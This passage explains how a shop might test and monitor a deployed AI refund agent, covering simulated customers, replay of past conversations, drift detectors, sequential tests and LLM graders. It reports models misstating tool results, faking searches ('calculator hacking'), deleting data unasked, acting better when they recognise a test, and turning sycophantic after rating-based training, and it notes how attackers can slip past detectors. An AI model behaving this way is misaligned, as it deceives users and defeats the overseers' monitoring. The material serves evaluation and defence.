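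### Simulating broadly and checking with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend running the full set of tasks with simulators, then giving people a smaller set that covers each domain and both easy and hard tasks. The shop could start by running its 1,000 test requests five times with each of three simulators based on different models, at least one of them grounded in its own customers' messages. At the 1.75 cents per conversation that Jain and Sandhu measured for one open-weight simulator, the 15,000 conversations would cost about $260, plus the cost of running the agent. If results differed by 10 points between simulators, the shop should not trust any one of them to within 10 points.

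The simulators need testing too. The shop can tell a copy of each one to accept wrong refunds without complaint, then check whether the shop's measures detect the change. It can also pair the simulator with a deliberately bad agent, as *ConvApparel* did with simulated shoppers, to see whether the simulated customer reacts as real ones do.

The next step is to divide the human conversations among kinds of request. A standard rule from survey statistics, which *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) applies to simulated users, gives each kind a number of conversations in proportion to its share of requests times the standard deviation of its outcomes. For a failure rate θ, the standard deviation is √(θ(1 − θ)). With invented figures and 300 conversations:

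| Kind of request | Share of requests | Failure rate with simulators | Conversations with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple returns | 70% | 2% | 135 |
| Exchanges | 20% | 15% | 98 |
| Disputed refunds | 10% | 40% | 67 |

A random sample of 300 requests would include only about 30 disputed refunds. The shop then weights the failure rates measured with people by its operational profile. If the failure rates measured with simulators are wrong, the estimate is less precise but not biased, because their results only determine how many conversations of each type to hold with people. If mistakes on disputed refunds also cost more, the shop can calculate the standard deviation in pounds, which would assign more of the conversations to disputed refunds.

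Three hundred conversations are too few to compare groups of customers. To have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point gap like the one between the two dialects, the shop would need about 310 conversations per group, or 78 people doing four tasks each. It would need somewhat more in practice, because one person's conversations resemble each other. A shop with a smaller budget should still recruit people who write like its customers, since a panel of fluent, young, educated testers would repeat a bias that many simulators have.

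Staff should record both the database result and the participant's verdict, and read every conversation where they disagree. These will include faulty test cases, correct refusals that annoyed the customer, and wrong refunds that pleased them. The shop can use some of the human conversations to improve its simulators, but it has to set others aside for checking the simulators. If the ranking of two versions of the agent reverses when people replace the simulators, and the difference is larger than the margin of error, the shop should choose the version that did better with people.

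## Forecasting failures by replaying past conversations

Simulated customers and recruited testers act out requests written for a test. A shop that already uses an agent also has records of real requests. Before switching to a newer model, it can give that model the old requests and count the mistakes. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations, calls it deployment simulation, and has published how its forecasts compared with what happened after release.

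### How a replay works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and delete everything that came after each one.
2. Let the new model write the next reply, in a copy of the system that serves real users.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
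4. Fix a grading instruction for each kind, have a language model grade every reply, and freeze the resulting rates as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

Suppose a customer asked for a refund on a leaking kettle and the current agent offered an exchange. The replay keeps the conversation up to the customer's request, removes the offer, and records what the new model does instead.

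The rate of misbehaviour c is r_c(X → Y) when the new model X answers messages from past conversations with the current model Y, and r_c(X) once people use X. The operator uses the first rate as the forecast of the second. In the earlier risk formula, P is the past traffic and Q the future traffic, so the forecast is good if Δ is small. Because the conversations are sampled at random, each kind of request appears about as often as customers send it, and the operator doesn't have to estimate an operational profile.

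The replay stops after one reply, so if the new model's reply contains a question, it goes unanswered. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That may not hold for a refund agent, which often decides whether to issue a refund only after several more messages.

### The forecast for GPT-5.4

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 11 involving forbidden content, such as hate speech, and nine involving misconduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

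Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for the earlier models in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered a forecast on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered a new, blind forecast on 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a category of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, predicted seven (54%). Three of its six misses were for extremism, where no model failed on any of the difficult prompts, so the test could not detect a change. When smaller changes are included, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

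OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release. Some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, so any method that can tell the common ones from the rare ones will score well. Correlation also doesn't reflect a consistent error, so forecasts that were all three times too high would still have a correlation of 1. The typical size of the error is more useful to an operator. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7.

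A GPT-5 model graded both the replays and the real conversations, so the comparison shows how well a replay predicts the grader's measured rates, which may differ from the true rates.

### Where the forecast failed

On average, the replay predicted no better than simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model (p = 0.66), though it came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows five of them, in cases per 100,000 replies.

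| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate speech | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The scoring rule gives common misbehaviour the most weight. What the replay gained by forecasting a threefold rise in misstated tool results almost exactly offset what it lost on fabricated facts. Most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast rate of calculator hacking was 21 times too low. Chance can't explain this, since a sample of about 200,000 replies would contain around 70 cases at the real rate, and the replay found about three.

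The replay beat the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. However, an operator learns which rates have changed only after release. For seven kinds, the replay's rate was at least a third below the previous model's real rate, but the real rate rose for three of them.

Comparing two replays is safer than comparing a replay with a real rate. For harassment, the replay gave rates of 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, which is almost no change. Both figures were too low, so comparing GPT-5.4's replay rate with GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 wrongly suggests a large improvement. Forecasts of whether a rate would rise or fall were more accurate because they compared two replays, which cancels out much of this bias. A shop should therefore put its current agent through the same replay as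 the new one.

### Old prompts or an unfaithful copy

A forecast can go wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the test system differs from the real one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and messages are then the same as in real use, so any gap between the replayed and real failure rates comes from the test system. Comparing this replay with GPT-5.4's replay of GPT-5.2's conversations shows the effect of the different messages.

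The errors multiply:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The effect of older messages (the first bracket) never exceeded a factor of about 2.5 in either direction. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the test system must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves users. They have since corrected this.

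The LENS experiment, by contrast, found that models did far worse on prompts from unfamiliar users. But Seegmiller and Preum tuned a separate model on each group's prompts, so the shift affected what each model had learned. In OpenAI's comparison, the same model answers both sets of messages. A replay from one ChatGPT model to the next also spans only a few months on the same service, and LENS found only a small loss over time. LENS also counted any worse answer as a loss, while OpenAI counted only misbehaviour.

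If a shop changes the model but keeps its customers, last month's messages are a reasonable basis for a forecast. If it opens in a new country, its records contain no messages from those customers, so the LENS result is the better warning. Even an error of a factor of 2.5 matters, because a shop that forecasts 1% wrong refunds could end up with 2.5%.

Using more recent messages may reduce this error. Williams and colleagues sampled from whole deployment periods, some lasting months, and later found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Part of that variation came from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions. But a longer window protects against seasonal effects, so a shop preparing for January returns could add messages from the previous January.

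### Replay without private records

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues had three models answer 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts of misbehavior were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

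Replaying public conversations works worst for agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as misreporting what a tool returned. This ratio compares raw errors, which probably become very large when a replay finds almost no cases. Still, about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting, so they give an agent few chances to go wrong.

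Public conversations can also be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories and had GPT-5.4 flag any misbehaviour. Eleven of the models had also been ranked using Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs of models. This may mean that everyday conversations reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

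Since WildChat contains little about shopping, a new shop would probably do better to replay chats and emails that its human staff have answered.

### Tests that look like tests

Models are also less likely to recognise replayed conversations as tests than written tests. Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete records of GPT-5.2's work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified as tests 98.9% to 100% of the runs from standard evaluations, which included coding tasks, mathematics competitions and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception. It did the same for 5.12% of replayed conversations and 5.38% of real ones. The real conversations it misclassified were mostly ones where people were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. It recognised the standard evaluations by their format, such as exam-style questions or a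 request to write a file named solution.py.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it takes to be tests (invented figures). If it recognises 99% of tests, its measured rate is about 0.12%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its rate in use is about 1.9%, which is 16 times the measured rate. OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

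The 98.9% to 100% figures measure what a model can work out when asked, but a model may not consider the question on its own. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that its alignment was being tested in 26.8% of the deception scenarios, in 1.2% of tests for cheating, and never in the ordinary tests of ability. It reasoned more often about how it would be graded or monitored, in 62% and 76% of runs in the two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.12% in real use. These figures may be too low because models can also notice a test without writing it down.

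### When the agent's tools reach the outside world

A chat reply depends only on the conversation, but an agent's reply may depend on hundreds of tool calls that read or change things outside the conversation. If the shop replayed a refund request with live tools, the new agent could pay the customer a second time. If it ran the request against today's records, the agent would see that the customer had already been refunded and correctly refuse, but the grader might mark the refusal as wrong.

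OpenAI addresses this by having another language model write what each tool would have returned. Williams and colleagues tested this method on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could consult the original conversation with its tool results, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run commands in the copied code if they did not depend on anything outside it.

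To test realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. A judge that could not tell them apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. GPT-5.4 picked it 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra material and 49.5% when it had all of it. The researchers tuned the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, and a better judge might still find differences.

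A later replay was less realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. Some of that gap may exist because Astra is quicker to suspect a test in any setting, but replay matched real use much more closely for GPT-5.2. The trend may continue, since *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

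In the same replay, a monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Awareness of the test does not obviously explain the difference, since Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags on the tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. The replay could include only tasks whose files OpenAI could restore, and OpenAI treats the result as evidence about internal use rather than a forecast for its customers.

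A shop's tools are easier to copy than a software company's. The shop can restore a copy of its database to the moment before each request and run the real refund function on it, as τ-bench does with its simulated retailer. It would only have to simulate what it can't copy, such as a courier's tracking service or a supplier's reply to an email.

### How many conversations a rare failure needs

The formula for repeated attacks also gives the chance that n replayed conversations contain at least one case of a failure that occurs at rate p. Setting that chance to 95% and solving for n gives:

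n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

| True failure rate | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of one sighting |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 35 in 100,000 (calculator hacking in GPT-5.4) | about 8,500 |
| 3 in 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | about 600,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million |

OpenAI does not expect its replay to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A shop with 1,000 conversations a month would probably detect only failures that affect at least 0.3% of them, unless it collected records for more than a month.

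Measuring how often a failure occurs takes far more data than seeing it once. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 100 sightings, which means roughly 280,000 conversations for a failure that occurs in 35 of every 100,000. Someone also has to notice an unfamiliar failure among the replies. Williams and colleagues assume that their automated search will find any new kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times. With about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, that would cover anything more common than about 3 in 100,000. Their only evidence for the assumption is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The search would have found it in a replay before that model's release, but they ran the search afterwards and the behaviour was fairly common.

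Operators can replay fewer conversations by choosing the risky ones. Suppose disputed refunds are 1% of conversations, and a failure occurs in 1 in 100,000 of them and nowhere else (invented figures). Its overall rate is 1 in 10 million. Finding it by replaying only disputed refunds would take about 300,000 conversations, and the operator would then multiply the measured rate by 1% to get the overall rate. This misses failures in other kinds of conversation. The operator would also need 30 million past conversations to find 300,000 different disputes. It could instead replay each dispute several times, which would reveal mistakes the agent makes only on some runs, but not mistakes that depend on a request no customer has sent yet.

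### Attacks that nobody has sent yet

Replaying more conversations can't make up for messages that are missing from the records. If customers have never tried a certain trick, a replay of 30 million conversations contains no examples of it, and neither does a replay of 1,000. The shop's tests had the same problem with gift returns, which never appeared in them, but an attacker looks for such gaps on purpose.

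Replays also understate the risk from attackers who are already active. People wrote the hostile messages in the records to defeat the old model. An adaptive attacker would adjust them to the new model, but the replay sends the old version once and records a refusal. The records will also contain few attacks on tools that only the new agent has, such as attempts to redirect a parcel when the old agent couldn't change delivery addresses. Some hostile messages may also be missing because OpenAI's sample leaves out users who don't share their data, and people planning an attack have a motive not to share theirs.

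Williams and colleagues therefore recommend replay alongside tests aimed at rare and severe failures. In the formula that splits failures between ordinary and hostile users, replay can estimate r_ordinary, and attacks on the new model by people or automated tools can estimate r_adversarial. Neither method can estimate the hostile share a, which can jump within a day. If the car dealership in Watsonville had replayed the conversations from the week before the screenshots spread, it would probably have found no one asking to buy a car for a dollar.

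## Monitoring an agent in use

A replay contains only messages that customers have already sent, so a shop also has to watch what its agent does after release. A monitoring system logs conversations, compares them with some standard and, when they differ too much, alerts someone who can act. There is little evidence on how well such systems work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Only nine of the 78 tested it on a live system, and 45 reported no formal evaluation. Software does most of the monitoring and alerting, while people still do much of the configuring of monitors, investigating of alarms and deciding how to respond.

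### What to log

For each conversation, the shop needs to log the messages, every tool call with its result, the money paid, and the versions of the model, instructions and return policy in force. Logging only the agent's final reply is not enough because, as Naveed and colleagues point out, an agent can reach a correct answer through an unsafe action. The policy version matters because a refund on day 20 may be a mistake under today's rules but correct under last month's.

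A shop that rents its model may not know when the model changes. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how developers using GPT-4 in March 2023 noticed changes in how it followed instructions and wrote code, although OpenAI had announced no update. Posts on a developer forum revealed the change about a week after it began, and no monitoring alert fired. Sending the agent the same test requests every night would help to reveal such a change. Because the requests and their correct outcomes stay the same, a lasting change in the results must come from the agent or its tools. Jackson and Khan, of the Vector Institute, describe nightly tests of this kind for an agent that analyses rental listings.

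Nightly tests can't show what customers have started to ask for. AI companies study this without having staff read private conversations. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar summaries and shows staff only the groups that include enough different people. Anthropic calls its version Clio. A shop could use this method to learn that requests for gift returns have become common, but the minimum group size would hide a trick that only three people had tried.

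### Comparing new requests with old ones

Input monitoring checks whether incoming requests differ from the reference distribution. As with MAUVE, a language model first turns each request into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares the two sets of embeddings:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are random requests from the reference distribution, y and y′ are random new requests, and k scores the similarity of two requests. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 when the two embeddings are identical and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by the constant σ. If the average similarity is 0.40 between two old requests, 0.38 between two new ones and 0.35 between an old and a new one (invented figures), MMD² is 0.08. If old and new requests came from the same distribution,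 MMD² would be 0.

Even if the requests have not changed in kind, the MMD² estimate will differ from 0 by chance. To allow for this, the shop can mix the old and new requests, split them at random into two sets, and calculate MMD² again. It repeats this 1,000 times and raises an alarm if the original value is larger than 95% of the values from the random splits.

Another method is to train a classifier to tell old requests from new ones, then test it on requests left out of training. If nothing has changed, its accuracy will be about 50%. With 400 test requests, half of them old, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55% would be fairly good evidence of a change. Staff can then read the requests that the classifier most confidently labels as new, whereas an MMD value alone doesn't identify which requests to read.

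Many companies use a simpler measure, the population stability index (PSI). The shop sorts requests into, say, ten kinds and adds up (q_k − p_k) × ln(q_k / p_k), where p_k is the share of kind k in the reference distribution and q_k is its share in new requests. A common rule of thumb treats a PSI above 0.1 as a moderate shift. But with ten kinds, even when nothing has changed, PSI exceeds 0.1 about 35% of the time with 100 new requests and about 2% of the time with 200. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) also found, in simulations of 30 days of monitoring, that PSI often gave false alarms with fewer than about 200 samples.

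Repeated testing adds false alarms. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run every day for 30 days, has a 79% chance of raising at least one if the days are independent. In the same simulations, a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each test as the number of tests grows, removed a large share of the false alarms but often made the monitor less sensitive to real changes.

A monitor may correctly detect a shift that does no harm, because the agent may handle the new mix of requests as well as the old one. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a shift as harmful if the average loss since release exceeds the loss under the original conditions by more than a tolerated amount, however much the requests have changed. The size of a shift is a poor measure of its harm.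 In the LENS experiment, Seegmiller and Preum found a smaller shift between user groups than between periods, yet the models lost about twice as many comparisons when the user group changed.

The lack of an alert from an input monitor is also only weak evidence that the agent still works correctly. Concept shift, such as a shorter return period, can leave the requests unchanged, and so can an unannounced update to the model.

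### How well alarms predict failures

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tests whether unusual text signals a failed conversation. It uses 660 airline and retail conversations from τ-bench, of which only 64 ended successfully. The monitor learned what successful conversations look like and scored others by how much they differed. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random failure higher than a random success, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

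| What the monitor used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of the agent's messages from those in successful runs | 0.551 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| The model's internal activations | 0.787 |

The text monitor did little better than chance and worse than counting the steps. It had scored 0.805 on an earlier set of conversations in which GPT-4o played the customer, but its score fell to 0.547 when an open model took over that role. A text monitor that works on simulated customers may therefore fail on real ones. Monitoring the activations, the numbers a model computes internally, worked in both cases, but a shop can read them only if it runs the model itself. The agent was a small, weak model that usually failed by giving up, so the results may not apply to a strong agent that makes rare mistakes.

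Even the best of these monitors would produce mostly false alarms. If the operator lets it flag 10% of successful runs, about 25% of its alerts are correct when 5% of runs fail, and 6% when 1% fail. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the monitor to rank conversations for human review.

Many other failure predictors have much higher reported scores, between 0.85 and 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of this comes from identifying which tasks are hard. In its example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the runs themselves and gives each one its task's failure rate scores 0.90. Among runs of the same task it scores 0.5, because it gives them all the same number.

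When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of the same task, monitors that looked only at the early part of a run scored 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping runs early saved resources only when a monitor scored about 0.84 to 0.93. A shop can therefore use such a monitor to send more disputed refunds to human staff, but it should not let the monitor cut off a particular customer in the first few messages.

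Monitors also need recalibration when the model changes. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) calibrated a monitor on one small open model and applied it to another doing the same tasks. The monitor scored 0.527 and flagged 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the second model's own runs, it scored 0.885. The shop would first need to collect healthy runs from the new model, so the monitor is least useful just after an update.

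An agent can give steady, coherent answers even when they are wrong. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026), three models tracked budgets, stock and similar records over 100 turns. They answered about 60% of the questions correctly in turns 1 to 5, but only about 10% after turn 20. For GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98, since a model that has lost track of the stock can give much the same wrong answer every time. Şenol also simulated how far accuracy must fall for a monitor to usually detect the drop within 33 turns. The required drop was about 0.5 with one conversation, 0.2 with six pooled and 0.1 with 18.

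### Grading a random sample

Outcome monitoring checks the agent's answers and actions directly. Staff grade a random sample of conversations as successes or failures. If they test the failure rate every day with an ordinary statistical test, false alarms accumulate, as they do with PSI. A sequential test avoids this, and *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) applied one to changes in language models' behavior.

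Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets on each graded conversation that the agent fails more often than the shop tolerates. The gambler's wealth after t conversations is:

W_t = W_(t−1) × (1 + L(Z_t − r0))

Z_t is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, r0 is the tolerated failure rate, and L is the size of the bet. If the true rate is r0 or lower, the wealth does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, by a theorem of Jean Ville, so the shop can check after every conversation and stop at any time without raising the false alarm rate.

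Suppose the shop tolerates 1% failures and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20. With L = 2, each failure multiplies the wealth by 2.98 and each success by 0.98. The alarm then sounds in cases such as these:

| Failures so far | Alarm sounds if they all occur within the first |
|---|---|
| 3 | 16 conversations |
| 4 | 71 conversations |
| 5 | 126 conversations |

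If the true rate r has risen to 3%, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by:

g = r × ln(1 + L(1 − r0)) + (1 − r) × ln(1 − L × r0) ≈ 0.0132

A bet of about 2 makes this growth fastest. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) gives the approximate waiting time for such tests as ln(1/α)/g, about 230 graded conversations here. The average is nearer 260, because the wealth can pass 20 only on a failure and usually lands well above it. A shop with 1,000 conversations a month would wait about a week if it graded all of them. If it graded one in ten, about 2,300 conversations would go by before the wealth passed 20, with some 46 more failures than the shop tolerates.

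How quickly the test detects a change depends on the size of the bet. If the failure rate rises only to 2%, detection takes about 1,500 conversations with a bet of 2 and about 770 with a bet of 1. The shop doesn't know the new rate in advance, so Zhou and colleagues average the wealth over a range of bets. This average grows nearly as fast as the wealth from the best bet.

The figure of 230 conversations is also for a test that starts when the failure rate changes. If the agent first fails at the tolerated rate of 1% for 500 conversations, the wealth typically falls to about a penny, and the alarm then comes about 570 conversations after the rise. One remedy, called CUSUM, is to reset the wealth to £1 whenever it falls below that. Dubey uses a rule of this type. With resets, the 5% limit no longer holds over the whole life of the test, so the shop has to set a higher threshold and wait longer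 for an alarm.

### When the grader is a language model

Staff time limits how many conversations people can grade, so operators often use a language model instead. Dubey tested one such grader, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of healthy runs, compared with the 90% and 2% assumed in the original plan. It detected every case in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which the agent took in corrupted material. Naagarajan and Streif got a worse result from a smaller open model, which classified 99% of runs as failures.

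With the error rates Dubey measured, a true failure rate of 1% would appear as 5.7%, and a true rate of 3% as 6.7%. A test that tolerates 1% would therefore raise an alarm almost at once, even if nothing were wrong. If the shop reset the tolerated rate to 5.7%, the test would need about 3,400 graded conversations to detect a rise in the true rate to 3%, compared with 230 for a perfect grader. Automated grading is cheap enough for that, but the grader's own error rate may also change as customers' requests change, and that would register as a change in the agent.

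The shop can correct the automated grader's estimate of the failure rate with a small number of human grades. Suppose the grader flags 4% of 10,000 conversations as failures. Staff also grade 500 random conversations and find failures in 2%, while the grader flags 5% of the same 500. The corrected estimate is 4% + (2% − 5%) = 1%. Zhang and colleagues build their risk monitor on this correction and prove that its false alarm rate stays within the chosen limit however bad the grader is, though a poor grader can still delay a true alarm.

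Sending staff only the conversations on which the grader is unsure can increase the number of labels a test needs, as Zhou and colleagues show for comparisons between two versions of a model. If staff rarely check the cases the grader is sure about, any confident mistake they find must be given a lot of weight. A valid test has to bet cautiously to allow for such a mistake, which slows it down. With a common sampling rule of this kind, the number of labels needed rose as the grader's accuracy went from 93.3% to 99.9%.

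Taking a majority vote of several graders, as Jackson and Khan do with three, helps only if the graders make different mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but still 10% when they all make the same mistakes. In a separate experiment on whether models would give dangerous advice, Jackson and Khan found that automated grading gave substantially different results from human grading, and they reported the human grades. They also check numerical answers against hand-calculated ones. Similarly, a shop can check refunds by comparing its payment records with its policy.

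### Attacks too rare to move an average

If one conversation in 10,000 is hostile, neither kind of monitoring is likely to detect it. A random sample of 500 conversations has only a 5% chance of including a hostile one. For input monitoring, if the other messages stay the same, the MMD between old and new traffic is 0.01% of the MMD between ordinary and hostile messages, which is far smaller than the chance differences between samples.

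A detector that examines every conversation can also raise mostly false alarms when hostile conversations are rare. Suppose it catches 99% of hostile conversations and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. If 100 in a million conversations are hostile, it flags 99 of them and 9,999 ordinary ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are right. Staff would need about 340 hours to review them all at two minutes each. The 99% catch rate is optimistic, because attackers can adjust their messages until the detector misses them. Blocking everything it flags would block 9,999 ordinary conversations, and a filter that discards suspicious material can also discard information the agent needs.

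The alarms become more useful when the detector covers only risky actions. If refunds over £200 make up 1% of conversations and include half of the hostile ones (invented figures), the same detector would flag about 50 hostile conversations and 100 honest ones. Staff could review those 150 before the shop paid any of the refunds.

Each risky action therefore needs its own check, preferably one that doesn't depend on recognising an attack. For example, the refund function can reject refunds to a card that wasn't used for the order. Dubey tested similar checks, which recalculated the totals in an agent's answer from the data it had received and confirmed that it had made every required tool call. They caught 96% of failures and flagged none of 63 healthy runs, whereas the statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of the healthy runs. In a later set of 120 runs, the checks caught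 93% of failures and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs. Because such checks compare the agent's work with its records, they would miss a customer's false claim about a broken kettle.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the operator gives the new version to a small share of users and widens access if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from a bad version. Since both versions serve customers during the same weeks, a Christmas rush affects them equally and doesn't distort the comparison. A small shop's number of conversations limits what it can learn, though. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1% failure rate from a 3% one, it would need to grade about 760 conversations with each version.

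OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o went wrong despite this kind of testing. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline tests generally looked good before release, and that people seemed to like the new version in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update because users in the trial had responded well.

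OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, its monitoring and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The trial had the same weakness as the training. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes can favour agreeable answers. The trial also relied on ratings and preferences, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on it whether or not its answers had improved. Similarly, a refund agent trained on customer ratings could learn to grant refunds it shouldn't, and it would score well in a trial that measured only satisfaction, despite the money lost.

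Testers' impressions can be wrong, and waiting to resolve every doubt would stop most releases. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over behaviour problems based on qualitative evidence, even when the metrics look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. A less disruptive response to a vague worry is to limit the release to a small share of users while someone writes a test for it. In this case, a few dozen prompts in which users described bad plans might have been enough for that test.

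### People who notice, and what they can do

People often find failures that automated tests miss. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studied silent failures in a working agent system with 4,286 tests and 827 other automated checks, all of which passed during most of the incidents. The most productive way to detect the failures was to have a person use the product as a customer would. The team now does this for 30 minutes a week and still finds more failures than the automated checks do. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the study collected failures that the tests had missed. A shop can do the same cheaply by having an employee return a kettle through the agent every week. It can also give customers a button for reporting wrong answers, though customers who received an undeserved refund won't press it.

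When someone finds a new attack, staff can add it to a filter's training examples and retrain the filter within hours or days. They usually add variations so that the filter also blocks similar messages. But training on thousands of rewordings of one trick may do little to help the filter block the next, as the PIPETTE experiments showed with agents. Before using the new filter, the shop should run it on ordinary messages to see how many honest customers it would block.

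*Nautilus Compass* (2026) is a tool that detects when prompts move away from an agent's usual tasks. It logs every alert, lets users mark each one as right or wrong, and retrains on their answers. Before adopting the new version, it runs a full evaluation of both the old and new versions. A shop with a public agent should let only its staff mark the alerts, because an attacker could otherwise report a correct alert as a mistake.

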